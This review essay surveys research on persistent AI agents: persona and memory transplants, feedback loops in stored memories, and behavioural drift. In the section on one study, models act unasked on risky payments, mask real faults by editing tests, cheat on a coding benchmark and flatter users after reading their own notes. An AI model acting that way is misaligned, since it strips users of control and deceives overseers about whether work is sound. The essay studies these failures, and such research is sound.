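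The benchmark compares separate installations and does not follow one agent through a model swap. Zhao and Zhao (2026), in *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents*, moved a working agent from OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.6 Sol, to Claude Code, running Claude Opus 5. Its identity and memory files stayed identical, and the records of its 22 earlier tasks survived. They call this mechanical continuity and do not claim that the agent behaved the same way afterwards. Testing this would require asking the behavioural questions before and after the move, and repeating them without a swap to measure ordinary variation.

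## What happens when two agents exchange identities or memories?

A transplant leaves the weights unchanged, so any difference it makes must come from the text. Alisch and colleagues first checked which features of a simulated society recur from run to run, then performed transplants on agents that had spent days in that society.

### The same society ten times

Each world had fifty agents running on Qwen3.5-122B, an open-weight model. Every agent had a fixed persona from Nemotron-Personas, a public collection of invented Americans, and a memory that started empty and that it could write to freely. The agents had no goals. They could post on a public feed, send private messages or join group workspaces, and the software woke them when a notification arrived or after 30 minutes without activity. Alisch and colleagues ran this world ten times from the same start, so the runs differed only through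 random picks and the resulting differences in timing.

In every run, the agents contacted many others in the first hours and then dropped most of them. Alisch and colleagues count two agents as in contact during any hour in which one messages, mentions or reads the other, and they call a pair lasting after seven such hours in a row. From one hour to the next, a pair that had recently made contact had a 57% chance of losing it, and a pair that had lost contact had a 1.4% chance of resuming it. A lasting pair had an 81% chance of staying in contact. On average, about 80 of the 1,225 possible pairs became lasting.

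Some pairs formed in several runs. The table compares the number of these repeated pairs with two baselines. In the first, every pair is equally likely to last. The second reshuffles the partners but preserves how many lasting partners each agent had in each run.

| Pairs that lasted in at least | Observed | Expected if all pairs are equally likely | Expected with each agent's number of partners fixed |
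|---|---|---|---|
| 1 run | 544 | 605 | 549 |
| 3 runs | 56 | 30 | 53 |
| 4 runs | 23 | 3.5 | 12.2 |
| 5 runs | 6 | 0.3 | 2.2 |

None of 400 reshuffles produced as many as 23 pairs that lasted in four or more runs, so chance is a poor explanation. But the excess over the second baseline is only about 11 pairs, and 370 of the 544 pairs lasted in just one run, so most of these relationships arose by chance in a particular run. The excess also disappears if pairs count as lasting after four hours of contact, though it holds at every threshold from five to ten hours.

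Fixing each agent's number of partners raises the baseline's expected count from 3.5 to 12.2, which can only happen if the same agents tend to be sociable across runs. All fifty agents had the same weights and started without memories, so this consistency almost certainly comes from their personas.

It is less clear what draws particular agents together. Similar personalities did not predict which pairs would last. Pairs that expressed similar and unusually strong emotions or traits in their first two hours were 1.24 to 1.30 times as likely to last as the average pair. However, how much the two agents talked in those hours was a better predictor, and adding the emotions and traits barely improved the prediction.

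### Swapping the persona or the memory

For the transplants, Alisch and colleagues ran another world with a 51st agent, whose persona was strongly authoritarian. At scheduled checkpoints, the software saved each agent's persona, memory and conversation history. The researchers could then load a copy of an agent outside the world, replace its persona or memory, and test it without changing the original.

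The test consisted of 40 tasks that produced 105 measures of personality and behaviour. The paper does not list the tasks, so it is unclear how much the measures reflect what an agent does rather than what it says about itself. Alisch and colleagues treat the 105 measures as coordinates and calculate how far an agent is from the centre of the ordinary population. They scale this distance so that 0 is the centre and 1 is the farthest the authoritarian agent was from it at any checkpoint.

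They repeated the exchange with twenty ordinary agents and averaged the results over ten checkpoints.

| Persona | Memory | Distance from the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 0.187 |
| Ordinary | Authoritarian | 0.604 |
| Authoritarian | Ordinary | 0.567 |
| Authoritarian | Authoritarian | 0.898 |

In Alisch and colleagues' summary, both transplants moved the recipient about 60% of the way to its donor. That figure seems to be the raw distance, which doesn't account for ordinary agents starting at 0.187. From that starting point, the memory covered about 59% of the remaining distance to the donor's 0.898, and the persona covered about 53%.

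The difference between the effects of memory and persona is small but statistically significant (p = 0.02), and memory had the larger effect in 15 of the 20 pairs. Alisch and colleagues had found no detectable difference in the first pair they tested. They reasonably conclude that neither factor dominates. The spread of the results also suggests that memory has a substantial effect. Scores varied less across twenty personas with the same authoritarian memory (standard deviation 0.043) than across twenty memories with the same authoritarian persona (0.075).

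The scale measures an agent's distance from the population, not from the donor, so an agent could become very unusual without becoming more authoritarian. If persona and memory changed entirely different answers, they would move the agent in directions at right angles to each other, and their combined distance would be √(0.567² + 0.604²) ≈ 0.83, not far from the authoritarian agent's actual 0.898. If they moved it in the same direction and their effects added up, the distance would be 1.17. So either the two effects overlap a good deal or they change partly different things. Publishing each recipient's distance to the donor would help to settle this.

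The twenty pairs also share one donor, one world and one model, so they are less varied than they sound. The donor was extreme, about 14 standard deviations outside the ordinary population. Another donor's persona might have far more or far less influence than its memory, and testing more recipients of the same authoritarian memory could not reveal that. Alisch and colleagues make the same point about their own design.

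### Transplants in a running world

Alisch and colleagues then tested whether a transplant changes how an agent behaves among other agents. They restarted the authoritarian world from its final state three times, for 24 hours each. In one restart, they left everything unchanged. In each of the other two, one agent kept its persona but received the other's memory store and conversation history. The earlier tests had exchanged only the memory store.

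| Persona | Memory and conversation history | Actions in 24 hours | Reads in 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authoritarian | Authoritarian | 0 | 0 |
| Ordinary | Authoritarian | 0 | 0 |
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 49 | 52 |
| Authoritarian | Ordinary | 4 | 9 |

The authoritarian agent had fallen silent before the restart, and the ordinary agent that inherited its memory and history also did nothing. The agents still wrote out their reasoning when they woke. In all 45 of its turns, the ordinary agent's wording was closer to the authoritarian agent's than to its own wording after a restart without the exchange. In the reverse exchange, the authoritarian agent's wording was closer to the ordinary agent's in all 43 turns.

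Alisch and colleagues conclude that the agents disregarded their personas. The last row of the table fits this conclusion less well. The agent with the authoritarian persona, when given an active agent's memory and history, took only 4 actions, compared with the donor's 49. Its activity stayed much closer to its original level than to the donor's, possibly because the persona it kept limited the effect of the new memory and history.

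Silence is also an easy pattern to pass on. A long history of the agent repeatedly waking up and doing nothing gives a model many examples to imitate, and Choi and colleagues found that a conversation history can carry habits even to a different model. The restart therefore cannot show that the memory store was responsible. Exchanging the store and the history separately would distinguish their effects.

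A second exchange used two active agents with ordinary personas, Leonard and Jacquelynn, instead of a silent donor. They again kept their personas and swapped memory and history. When restarted unchanged, Jacquelynn sent 53 messages directed at other agents, all to one lasting partner. With Leonard's memory and history, Jacquelynn sent 1,148, of which only 10% went to the old partner and 37% went to agents who had been Leonard's lasting partners.

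Other agents responded to the change. Leonard's partner Mary, whom the researchers had not altered, sent Leonard 574 directed messages in the unchanged restart. After the exchange, Mary sent none to Leonard's account and 30 to Jacquelynn's, which now had Leonard's memory. However, the agent in Leonard's account kept writing to Mary, because the account still followed Mary and received Mary's posts. The platform stores an agent's list of follows separately from its persona and memory, and this list can also sustain a behaviour.

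Alisch and colleagues also exchanged the personas of Leonard and Jacquelynn while leaving memory and history in place. They scored each agent on a scale where 0 means it behaves as it did in the unchanged restart and 1 means it behaves like the donor, the agent whose persona it received. This scale measures movement towards the donor, which distance from the population does not. They scored emotions and traits using the internal activations of other models reading the agents' text.

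| What they measured | Memory and history exchanged (4 agents) | Persona exchanged (2 agents) |
|---|---|---|
| Private messages as a share of all messages | 0.93 | 0.13 |
| Wording of the reasoning | 0.59 | −0.9 |
| Traits expressed | 0.53 | −0.05 |
| Number of actions | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Amount of reading | 0.9 | 1.0 |

Persona affected an agent's activity level about as strongly as memory and history did. It had little effect on whether the agent chose public posts or private messages, and it did not make the agent's reasoning or expressed traits more like the donor's. The exact numbers mean little with so few agents from a single world, but the pattern suggests that persona and history influence different aspects of behaviour.

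### Does a memory carry experience or a second description?

An agent writes its memories in the voice of its persona. An authoritarian agent, for example, might note that it values order and that the others lack discipline. Any agent that later loads those notes reads a description of an authoritarian, so the transplant would have given the recipient a second identity text. If the two texts conflicted, the recipient might well end up about halfway between them, which is roughly what happened.

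Alisch and colleagues acknowledge that persona and memory are "coupled", but still infer that experience alone is enough to change an agent's measured behaviour. The experiment shows only that a memory is enough. It is still unclear how much of that effect comes from the events in the memory and how much from the agent's account of itself.

Memories can steer an agent even if the events in them never happened. *MemoryForge* expands a short persona description into an invented life story and retrieves the memories that suit each situation. In a role-playing test with 200 personas, scored from 1 to 5, GPT-5.4 mini averaged 4.61 with the invented memories and 4.14 with the short description. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite averaged 4.71 and 4.54. The agents had no past experience that could explain the improvement, but it may come from having more text to work with, since the memories add a lot of detail.

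Memories can also contain much of the same information as the persona behind them. In *HEART-Bench*, Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a language model write 1,000 memories for each of eleven invented characters, based on a personality profile. They screened the memories for passages that explained the character's psychology too openly. In each of 673 questions, the tested model had to choose how a given character would respond to a situation. The three wrong answers were other characters' responses. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 26% with neither profile nor memories, 65% with memories alone, 73% with the profile alone and 78% with both.

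The memories raised the score by 39 points on their own but by only about 5 when the model already had the profile, so most of the information they gave the model was also in the profile. The test's design makes this result more likely, because experts had used the profile to decide which answers were right.

Peng and colleagues also varied whose memories the model received, using a subset of 176 questions and averaging over 16 models. Accuracy was 42.6% with the character's own memories of relevant events, 36.7% with a random selection of the character's own memories, and 23.5% with another character's memories of relevant events, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing. Whose memories they were mattered more than whether they were relevant. The models seem to have used the memories largely to infer who the character was, much as they would use an identity text.

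Experience does have some effect of its own. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI Personas Grow?*, kept an agent's persona fixed and told it that it had gone through a major life event, such as a promotion or a divorce. The researchers wrote the events and used the same ones for every persona, so the events could not restate any one persona. After the agents reflected on an event, their answers to a Big Five personality questionnaire moved by 0.10 to 0.24 points on a five-point scale, depending on the model, compared with 0.03 to 0.08 points when the questionnaire was repeated without an event. Announcing the event without the reflection also moved the answers more than repeating the questionnaire did.

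These shifts are modest compared with the differences between the personas, whose scores had a standard deviation of about 0.7. They also hardly carried over to behaviour. When the agents had to make concrete decisions, changes in their questionnaire answers had a correlation of at most 0.11 with changes in their choices. One announced event is much less experience than several days in a society, so experience could matter more for the agents in Alisch and colleagues' worlds. Still, the result gives a reason to suspect that self-description accounted for much of the transplants' effect.

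The cleanest control would be a memory with the same self-description but no experience of the society. An experimenter could have the authoritarian persona invent a diary without entering the world, make it as long as the real memory, and give it to the same twenty recipients. If the recipients also ended up at about 0.604, living in the society would have added nothing measurable.

The opposite control would keep the events and remove the self-description. A writer who had not seen the persona could turn each memory into a plain record of who did what and when. This would separate the two less completely, because a record of an agent giving orders still suggests an authoritarian persona.

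An experimenter could avoid this problem by using donors that never had a persona. In *Spontaneous Emergence of Agent Individuality through Social Interactions in LLM-Based Communities*, Takata, Masumori and Ikegami (2024) placed ten such agents on a grid, where they could move around and send messages to their neighbours. The agents all used the same model and started with no memories. According to Alisch and colleagues, these agents developed measurably different personalities. Their memories could contain self-descriptions, but only ones that came from what happened to them.

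Alisch and colleagues may already have data that would show whether the authoritarian agent's own memories made it more extreme. Their published averages leave out the first checkpoint, when the agent's memory was still empty and only its persona could affect its score. If it already scored about 0.9 there, its own memories added little, and its lower score with an ordinary agent's memories came from the conflict between those memories and its persona. If it scored about 0.57, its later memories made it more extreme.

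### The same personas on other models

The transplants held the model fixed, so they cannot show how much the weights matter. Alisch and colleagues provide some evidence by running the fifty ordinary personas on three other models. The table shows how many lasting partners the average agent had, out of a possible 49, and how much of its lasting contact was with its favourite partner.

| Model | Runs | Lasting partners per agent | Contact with the favourite |
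|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 10 | 2.6 | 61% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 10 | 3.2 | 58% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 1 | 23 | 13% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1 | 39 | 5% |

Agents on Qwen settled into a few close relationships, while agents on Gemini kept up contact with most of the population without a clear favourite. Alisch and colleagues describe the Gemini agents' engagement as shallow. GLM and Gemini had only one run each, but Qwen's ten runs were far too similar for chance to explain differences this large. The personas, tools and empty memories were the same across models, so the weights must account for much of the difference, although model-specific settings may contribute. Whether an agent keeps to one partner or talks to everyone is closer to a behavioural mode than anything in the test of 105 measures.

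The recurring pairs did not appear with another model either. In ten runs with Llama 4 Scout, no pair lasted in four or more runs, although the baseline with fixed numbers of partners predicted 1.9 such pairs. With an excess as large as Qwen's, there would have been about 3.7 such pairs, and the chance of finding none would have been only about 2%. So the personas alone do not determine which agents pair up.

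Changing the personas while keeping Qwen also changed the number of lasting partners. The average agent had about 5 with two other collections of personas and 13 with a third. The range was wider across the models in the table, but a different choice of models or personas could reverse that comparison.

Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, ran thirteen agents for a week on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and varied the personality file, the model, and a file of operating rules and memory settings. The personality file had the strongest influence and produced very large differences in reply length. The model and the rules file had more moderate effects, on rhetorical style and the range of topics. A personality file can easily control length, so the gap between its effect and the others might be smaller for behaviour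 that the file does not mention.

Testing the interaction account would require repeating the transplants on a second model, which no one has done yet. Peng and colleagues' results suggest that the outcome would differ. They gave every model the same memories, which raised accuracy by 13 percentage points for Qwen3.5-122B, the model in Alisch and colleagues' worlds, and by 39 points for Gemini 3.8 Flash. If Gemini also relies more on memories when it acts as an agent, a transplanted memory might move its behaviour much closer to the donor's than it moved Qwen's.

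## How does persistent memory make an agent repeat itself?

Suppose a coding agent fixes a bug by rewriting a whole function and saves a note about it. A week later, it meets a similar bug, and the software finds the note and adds it to the prompt. The agent rewrites the whole function again and saves a second note, so the store now has two notes that favour rewriting. A model also imitates its own earlier replies within one context, but that influence ends with the session unless persistent memory brings the old example back in later ones.

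Du, whose equations describe this loop in general, points out that one bad entry can affect an agent for many steps. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) divides the memory into records of what the agent did and how it turned out, and rules or summaries that a model inferred from those records. The software can retrieve entries from both, and every task adds a new record. The strength of the loop depends on what the software writes, what it retrieves and how it summarises.

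### Following stored examples

In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) ran three agents through long series of tasks. One wrote code to answer questions about health records, one planned paths for a self-driving car, and one identified attacks in network traffic. Most runs used GPT-4o-mini. For each new task, the software retrieved one to four past tasks with similar inputs, along with what the agent had done in each.

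The more a new task resembled the tasks retrieved from memory, the more the agent's output resembled the outputs stored with them. Xiong and colleagues call this *experience following*. The correlation alone is weak evidence of copying, because similar traffic situations often require similar paths, so the outputs would match even if the agent ignored its memory.

A second experiment gives better evidence. The driving agent received the same retrieved examples, but with correct paths in place of its own. It immediately did better, so mistakes in the stored examples must have been causing some of its new mistakes. When the software stored every result, or every result that a language model approved, the gap between the agent using its own paths and the agent given correct ones widened over the run, because copied mistakes went back into the store as more examples to copy.

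What the software writes therefore matters a great deal. The table shows success rates for four policies, all of which started from the same small store of correct examples. The first policy relied on those examples throughout.

| What the software adds to the store | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every result | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
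| Results that a language model approves | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Results that pass a check against the correct answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

A strict check improves the agent's records. The agent still follows them, but this tendency now spreads good solutions instead of mistakes.

Deleting records also affects which habits survive. Xiong and colleagues deleted records when the tasks that had used them went badly. This raised accuracy on the health-records task from 38.9% to 42.7% with the strict check, but lowered accuracy on the network-attack task from 60.7% to 53.1% with the language model as judge. The records deleted under the strict check tended to be ones the agent had not followed closely, even though the inputs were similar. Deleting records this way may therefore make an agent repeat itself more, even as its answers improve.

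### How much does the loop add?

An agent with a bad memory would make some of its mistakes anyway. Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents*, estimated how many more it makes because of its memory. Their agent wrote database queries for 1,534 questions, graded its own answers, and saw the four most similar past questions with their grades each time. Let e be its error rate and p the share of approved records that are actually wrong. Then

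e = e₀ + κp

p = eℓ / [eℓ + (1 − e)s]

Here e₀ is the error rate when all the retrieved records are clean, and κ is how much that rate rises when they are all wrong. The agent approves a wrong answer with probability ℓ and a right one with probability s. The second equation gives the share of approved answers that are wrong.

The estimates were e₀ = 0.32, κ = 0.38, ℓ = 0.76 and s = 0.90. If memory had no influence on errors (κ = 0), 28% of the approved records would be wrong. With the loop, the equations settle at 45%, close to the actual figure of 42%. Near that point, a one-point increase in p leads to an increase of only about 0.38 points in the next round. This corresponds to a gain of 0.38 in the toy model of a lean and a gain, so errors level off well before they fill the store.

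The estimate of κ may be too high, however, because similarity search retrieves questions like the current one, and the agent may get all of them wrong for the same reason, whether or not it reads its memory. Asadolahi and colleagues found that the slope persisted among simple, moderate and challenging questions, which removes part of this problem. But when they recalculated the slope using the eight most similar records, it rose to 0.44, although the agent had read only four. Records the agent never saw cannot have influenced it, so some of the slope probably reflects how hard that kind of question is.

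Firmer evidence comes from an intervention by Asadolahi and colleagues, who identified suspicious records by how their stored queries behaved when run, and marked those records as wrong. Accuracy rose from 54.0% to 56.9%, averaged over two runs. An agent without memory scored 52.4%, so the self-graded memory helped overall even before this correction.

### Rules that bring themselves back

Many agents store rules as well as records. A rule is shorter than a record and applies to more situations, so a single mistake can affect more of them. *CaliMem* (Li, Li et al., 2026) describes an agent that chose training data for a program that identifies cell types. When the agent combined rebalancing, which changes the mix of cell types in the data, with a filter it was already using, the score fell from 0.860 to 0.853. The agent then wrote in its memory that rebalancing does not help, and this claim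 kept it from trying rebalancing with any other filter.

Such a rule is hard to correct because an agent that follows it never collects the results that could refute it. To address this, Li and colleagues make the agent predict each score before a trial and revise its claims when the prediction fails. In their example, an agent that expected a gain of 0.01 and saw a loss of 0.007 would attribute the loss to combining rebalancing with the filter, and would keep rebalancing as an option.

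A rule can also return after someone deletes it. For example, a household robot with the rule "search the cabinets first" might produce twenty records that all begin with the cabinets, some of which end in success. If a model then looks for lessons in those records, it may well write the same rule again, even without seeing the original. Wang and colleagues call this *error reproduction* when the rule is faulty.

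The researchers compared several memory designs on three open-weight models. Each agent went through ten iterations of 50 training tasks. After each iteration, the researchers froze the agent's memory and tested it on other tasks. The table shows final success rates on two of the three benchmarks: ALFWorld, which consists of household tasks described in text, and WebShop, a simulated online shop.

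| What the agent keeps | ALFWorld: Llama | ALFWorld: Qwen | ALFWorld: Gemma | WebShop: Llama | WebShop: Qwen | WebShop: Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 29.3% | 70.4% | 72.7% | 33.3% | 36.0% | 43.3% |
| Records | 41.6% | 84.4% | 96.0% | 45.3% | 50.7% | 48.0% |
| Inferred rules | 42.7% | 84.7% | 92.7% | 37.3% | 38.3% | 45.3% |
| Records and rules | 33.3% | 81.9% | 95.3% | 35.3% | 47.0% | 51.3% |
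| Records, with temporary rules | 54.7% | 96.0% | 97.3% | 46.3% | 54.0% | 53.3% |

Adding stored rules alongside Llama's records lowered its success by 8 to 10 points, but Gemma gained 3 points on WebShop from the same change.

The last row is Wang and colleagues' remedy, which they call *Anti-Persistence*. The agent keeps its records and their outcomes but no rules. For each new task, it either reads the relevant records directly or has a model turn them into fresh guidance. The guidance can be a pattern to imitate, a plan, or a list of mistakes to avoid. The agent uses a log of past results on similar tasks to help choose among these options, and it discards the guidance after the task.

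That design differs from the others both in what it discards and in choosing how to use the records, so Wang and colleagues ran a version that saved the guidance for later tasks. Saving the guidance clearly lowered success, especially for Llama, the weaker model, which fell from 54.7% to 26.7% on ALFWorld and from 46.3% to 34.0% on WebShop. Qwen lost 3.3 and 6.7 points, respectively.

The harm could come entirely from agents rereading bad rules, even if they never infer the same rule twice. To test whether bad rules also lead agents to infer more bad rules, Wang and colleagues tracked which rules were in the prompt when the agent produced each record. They flagged a rule if test runs that retrieved it succeeded at least 5 percentage points less often than runs that did not. In most of the six settings, rules inferred from records produced with a flagged rule in the prompt were more likely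 to be flagged too, by up to 55 percentage points.

This is only an association, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. Hard tasks could produce poor results under both the old rule and the new one. We also can't tell how reliable the 55-point gap is without the number of rules in each group. An experimenter could establish the cause by planting a faulty rule in a random half of the agents, deleting it after a few dozen tasks, and counting how often each half writes that rule afterwards.

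Rules can still influence an agent's later behaviour after they are discarded. Temporary guidance affects what the agent does, the record of those actions stays in memory, and later guidance may come from that record.

Careful screening only partly solves the problem. When GPT-5.5 vetted each new rule before it entered memory, Qwen's success on WebShop with rules alone rose from 38.7% to 46.0%. But adding the approved rules to the Anti-Persistence design lowered Qwen's success from 56.0% to 44.0%. Perhaps individually sound general rules can still distract an agent from guidance written for the task.

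### Summaries of summaries

When an agent repeatedly summarises its memory, each summary feeds into the next. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) took 19 visual puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved without memory and had the model write down lessons from the correct solutions. The model still solved every puzzle when it summarised all the solutions together, but its success rate fell to about 53% by the tenth round when it updated its lessons after each puzzle.

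The solutions were the same and correct, so the rewriting caused the damage. Each version of the lessons was based on the previous one, so an early mistake could affect every later version. Zhang and colleagues also found that summaries tend to drop the conditions under which a lesson applies.

This loop may lose a habit that depends on details if the summaries leave those details out. It may also spread a habit that fits into a short sentence to tasks where it doesn't belong. Keeping full records avoids both problems but takes up much more of the context.

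### Repeating decisions more than people do

Success rates are a poor measure of repetition, because the right answer may be the same every time. *Mini-Psych-Agent* (Cao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) compared agents with people on 25 interactive psychological tasks. The study used GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Qwen3.8 Flash, and varied what each agent could read about its earlier decisions.

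For nine of the tasks, they measured up to 44 features of behaviour, such as how often a player switches between options. They estimated the normal human range with neural networks trained on people's choices. The middle column of the table gives the share of features within that range. The right-hand column shows how often agents picked the same door as in the previous round of a game in which the player picks a door and then one of the options behind it.

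| What the agent reads about earlier decisions | Features in the human range | Same door again, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 53% | 36–48% |
| Everything | 34% | 67–96% |
| The last six | 43% | 62–88% |
| The six most similar | 47% | 46–80% |
| Summaries, plus recent decisions in full | 43% | 58–97% |

The networks trained on human choices repeated their door choice about 49% of the time. Most agents with a memory repeated theirs far more often, and the full history had the largest effect on the features overall. In this game, a memory of six similar decisions led to less repetition than a memory of the last six, so the amount of text is not the only factor.

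Some of this repetition was clearly a mistake. In certain rounds, the goal of the door game was reversed, so a choice that had just earned a reward was no longer a good guide. People repeated their choice 25% of the time in these rounds, while DeepSeek with any kind of memory and GPT with three of the four kinds repeated it 81–99% of the time.

Memory can also end a repetitive habit. In one task, GPT had to say whether the current item matched one shown a few steps earlier. Without memory, it had no way to know and answered "no match" 96% of the time. With its full history, its accuracy rose from about 50% (chance) to 77.5%. Across 17 tasks, memory increased the share of optimal choices by an average of 7.5 percentage points.

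These results apply most directly to short games. Cao and colleagues emptied the memory between runs, so they did not test whether habits last from one session to another. The models also had to answer without writing out any reasoning, and a model that reasons first might detect more often that the goal has changed. Not every combination became less human. Qwen went from 50% of features in the human range to 57% when it read the six most similar decisions.

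### Conventions in a notebook

Two agents can also use memory to keep a shared habit. In *From Signals to Structure*, Talebirad, Redman and colleagues (2026) had two copies of GPT-5.4 mini invent a code. In each round, both were shown four objects from a set of eight, such as "small red circle". The sender was told which one was the target and sent a short string of letters, and the receiver had to guess the target. The strings had no meaning at the start. Both agents also received a history of the most recent rounds, usually the last 20, and in some games each had a private notebook of up to 150 words, which it rewrote every round.

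When there were 25 possible strings, pairs with notebooks guessed correctly in 86.7% of the last 50 rounds, compared with 74.7% for pairs without them. In single games with 64 possible strings, pairs without notebooks scored 52% whether they saw 20 rounds of history or 40, while a pair with notebooks and only ten rounds of history scored 94%. An agent can still read a convention in its notebook after the rounds that established it have dropped out of the history.

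Notebooks did not help when there were only eight strings for the eight objects. A perfect code then needs every string. If a sender has used one string for two objects, the agents can fix the code only by switching one of the objects to an unused string, and they rarely agreed on which. Such a clash in the first few rounds usually lasted for the rest of the 200-round game. Runs either went well or remained poor, apparently depending on which objects came up early.

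The agents could also break a convention that worked. With 27 possible strings, pairs with notebooks reached 76.7% in rounds 101–150 but fell to 65.3% in the last 50. The senders' notebooks suggest that this happened because some senders gave an established string to a different object, which made the receiver's notes wrong. Talebirad and colleagues call this *convention drift*. They had only three games of this kind, and the results differed greatly between games, so the drop could be partly chance.

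More rigid notes did not solve the problem. In another design, each agent kept a list whose entries changed only when the agent edited them. Old and contradictory entries accumulated, and the pairs finished at 52.7%. A convention can fail because an agent changes it too readily or because the agent never removes outdated entries. The best result with 27 strings, 82.7%, came from a table that the software compiled from successful rounds and that both agents could read but neither could edit.

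### Memory can keep a habit without having started it

The habits in these experiments began in different ways. The driving agent followed correct examples that researchers had supplied, the database agent followed its own wrong answers, and the signalling pairs kept repeating what had happened by chance in the first few rounds. Once a record is in the store, the cycle works the same way whatever produced the record. An agent that returns to philosophy every day may therefore have a strong inclination towards it in its weights, or it may have written one philosophical note early on and kept retrieving it.

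None of the experiments shows this for a behavioural mode as such. Most measured success, and an agent can succeed or fail whether or not it repeats itself. Measures of resemblance to people can also mislead. In the door game, GPT with its full history picked the same door 95.8% of the time, yet its choices scored higher than real participants' on how probable they would be for a human.

A direct test would use agents running on the same model with no assigned task, and give each one a single planted memory, chosen at random, of either a software project or a philosophical essay. If the two groups were still doing different things after twenty sessions, the planted memory would be the cause. Comparing them with two more groups, given the same memories but unable to write new ones, would show how much of the difference came from the agents adding to their own memory.

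## How does memory change an agent over time, and can the change be reversed?

Memory can change what an agent does in situations very different from the one it remembers. Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues studied this in five Claude models and GPT-5.6 (*The Memory Trap*, 2026). Each model first completed a harmless scripted session. It then got a different task in a fresh session, with either no memory, a transcript of the earlier session, or its own note about that session.

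### Lessons that spread too far

In one experiment by Liang and colleagues, the first session was a small coding chore, such as deleting an old to-do file. When the agent asked for confirmation, the user told it not to ask. The later tasks had much higher stakes, such as applying payment settings that would send about $1.2 million to an unverified account. In each of the 200 scenarios, the agent could find a reason to check with the user by investigating first, and the researchers counted acting without asking as unsafe.

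In another experiment, an agent first made ten software repairs in which the code was right and a test was out of date, so it correctly updated the test. It was then given 50 cases in which the test was right and the code was broken, but it could not edit the code. In one, a permission check gave unknown users administrator rights. The agent should have left the failing test alone and reported the fault. The researchers counted how often it instead *masked* the fault by changing the test until it passed.

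The unsafe-action figures below average the everyday and coding scenarios.

| Model | Unsafe action: no memory | Unsafe action: transcript | Unsafe action: note | Masking: no memory | Masking: transcript | Masking: note |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 0.5% | 33% | 80% | 11% | 45% | 78% |
| Opus 4.7 | 0.5% | 17% | 54% | 12% | 9% | 77% |
| Sonnet 5 | 8% | 11% | 39% | 3% | 1% | 82% |
| Opus 4.8 | 1% | 16% | 16% | 5% | 1% | 41% |
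| Fable 5 | 1% | 2% | 5% | 0% | 0% | 5% |

Notes raised both rates in every model. GPT-5.6's masking rate rose from 36% to 96%, while both of Fable 5's rates rose only slightly. A safety filter ended many of Fable 5's sessions in the second experiment, which kept its masking rates down. The chores were all coding tasks, but the notes affected everyday tasks, such as cancelling a care visit, about as much as coding tasks.

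An agent can overgeneralise when it writes a memory or when it applies one. It makes an error in writing if the memory, as worded, covers situations in which the original session doesn't justify the lesson. If the agent acts on the memory in a situation that neither the wording covers nor the session justifies, it made the error in applying it. A transcript records the session exactly, so it covers the same situations as the session does, and any harm it causes comes from the way the agent applies it.

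By this reasoning, Sonnet 4.6 makes serious errors in applying memories, since it acted unsafely a third of the time with only a transcript. In the test-repair experiment, transcripts did no harm to Sonnet 5 or to either Opus model, but their own notes led to a lot of masking. This masking seems to come from the models turning ten specific repairs into a procedure such as "when a test disagrees, update the test". The gap between transcript and note doesn't measure only writing errors, though, because a short instruction may be easier to follow than a long transcript even when both have the same scope.

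The notes were broader than the instructions. A model judge rated the scope of both from 0 (one action on one occasion) to 4 (general permission, even for irreversible actions that affect others). The median instruction scored 1 and the median note 3. One note recorded that the user "does not want to be asked for confirmation before taking actions". One of the six phrasings of the instruction, "you don't need to keep asking me", was ambiguous because it sounds like a lasting request, but few people would take it to cover a payment to an unverified account.

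The test-repair notes also increased cheating on ImpossibleBench, a coding benchmark whose tests contradict the specification, so an agent can pass only by cheating. Opus 4.8's cheating rate rose from 29% to 74%, while Sonnet 4.6's rose by only 4 points. Part of Opus 4.8's increase came from more runs finishing within the message limit, but its rate among finished runs still rose from 60% to 95%.

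Different memories can also push models in opposite directions. Sonnet 4.6's notes on users who had asked for kindness during a hard time led it to prefer the user's weaker poem in 55% of pairs, up from 21%. Opus 4.7's notes on users who had suffered from lenient feedback led it to assert flaws in 60% of sound arguments, up from about 1%. The memory determined the direction of these changes, and their size varied by model.

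More experience did not always have a larger effect. Sonnet 5 masked 54% of the faults after one repair session and about 80% after five, ten and fifteen. Opus 4.8 masked 7% after one session, 8% after five, 41% after ten and 18% after fifteen. Each figure comes from only six notes, so one or two unusual notes could explain the drop from 41% to 18%.

These are choices in single tasks, in scenarios the researchers designed to provoke failures, so the rates do not measure how often such failures happen in ordinary use. The results still show that a lasting change can begin with one reasonable request.

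### Agents that edit their own identity text

The notes changed how agents behaved but did not change their identity text. In the *MicroVerse* simulation, agents can rewrite that text. Its 25 agents ran on Claude Haiku 4.5 and lived in a desert where they needed water to survive. Each had a fixed profile of its values, moral boundaries, personality and goals, plus a copy it could edit. Agents rated each new memory for importance. When an agent's ratings added up to a threshold, the software showed the agent both profiles and its most important memories, and prompted it to say whether it had changed.

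Revisions were rare. In three 40-step runs, five agents revised their profiles at a threshold of 40, two at 80 and one at 150. The revisions came at step 19, 27 and 35 on average, respectively. A lower threshold gives an agent more chances to revise, so the software largely controls the pace of change.

In nine longer runs of up to 300 steps, the agents added 111 moral boundaries. The largest group, with 27, concerned self-deception, as in "I will not rationalize inaction as strategy". In the three runs with published results by character type, no type ended with fewer boundaries than it started with. The most ruthless characters gained nine boundaries in one run, but their net gain in boundaries that protect other people was only one. The profiles therefore moved towards self-scrutiny, with only weak signs that ruthless characters became kinder.

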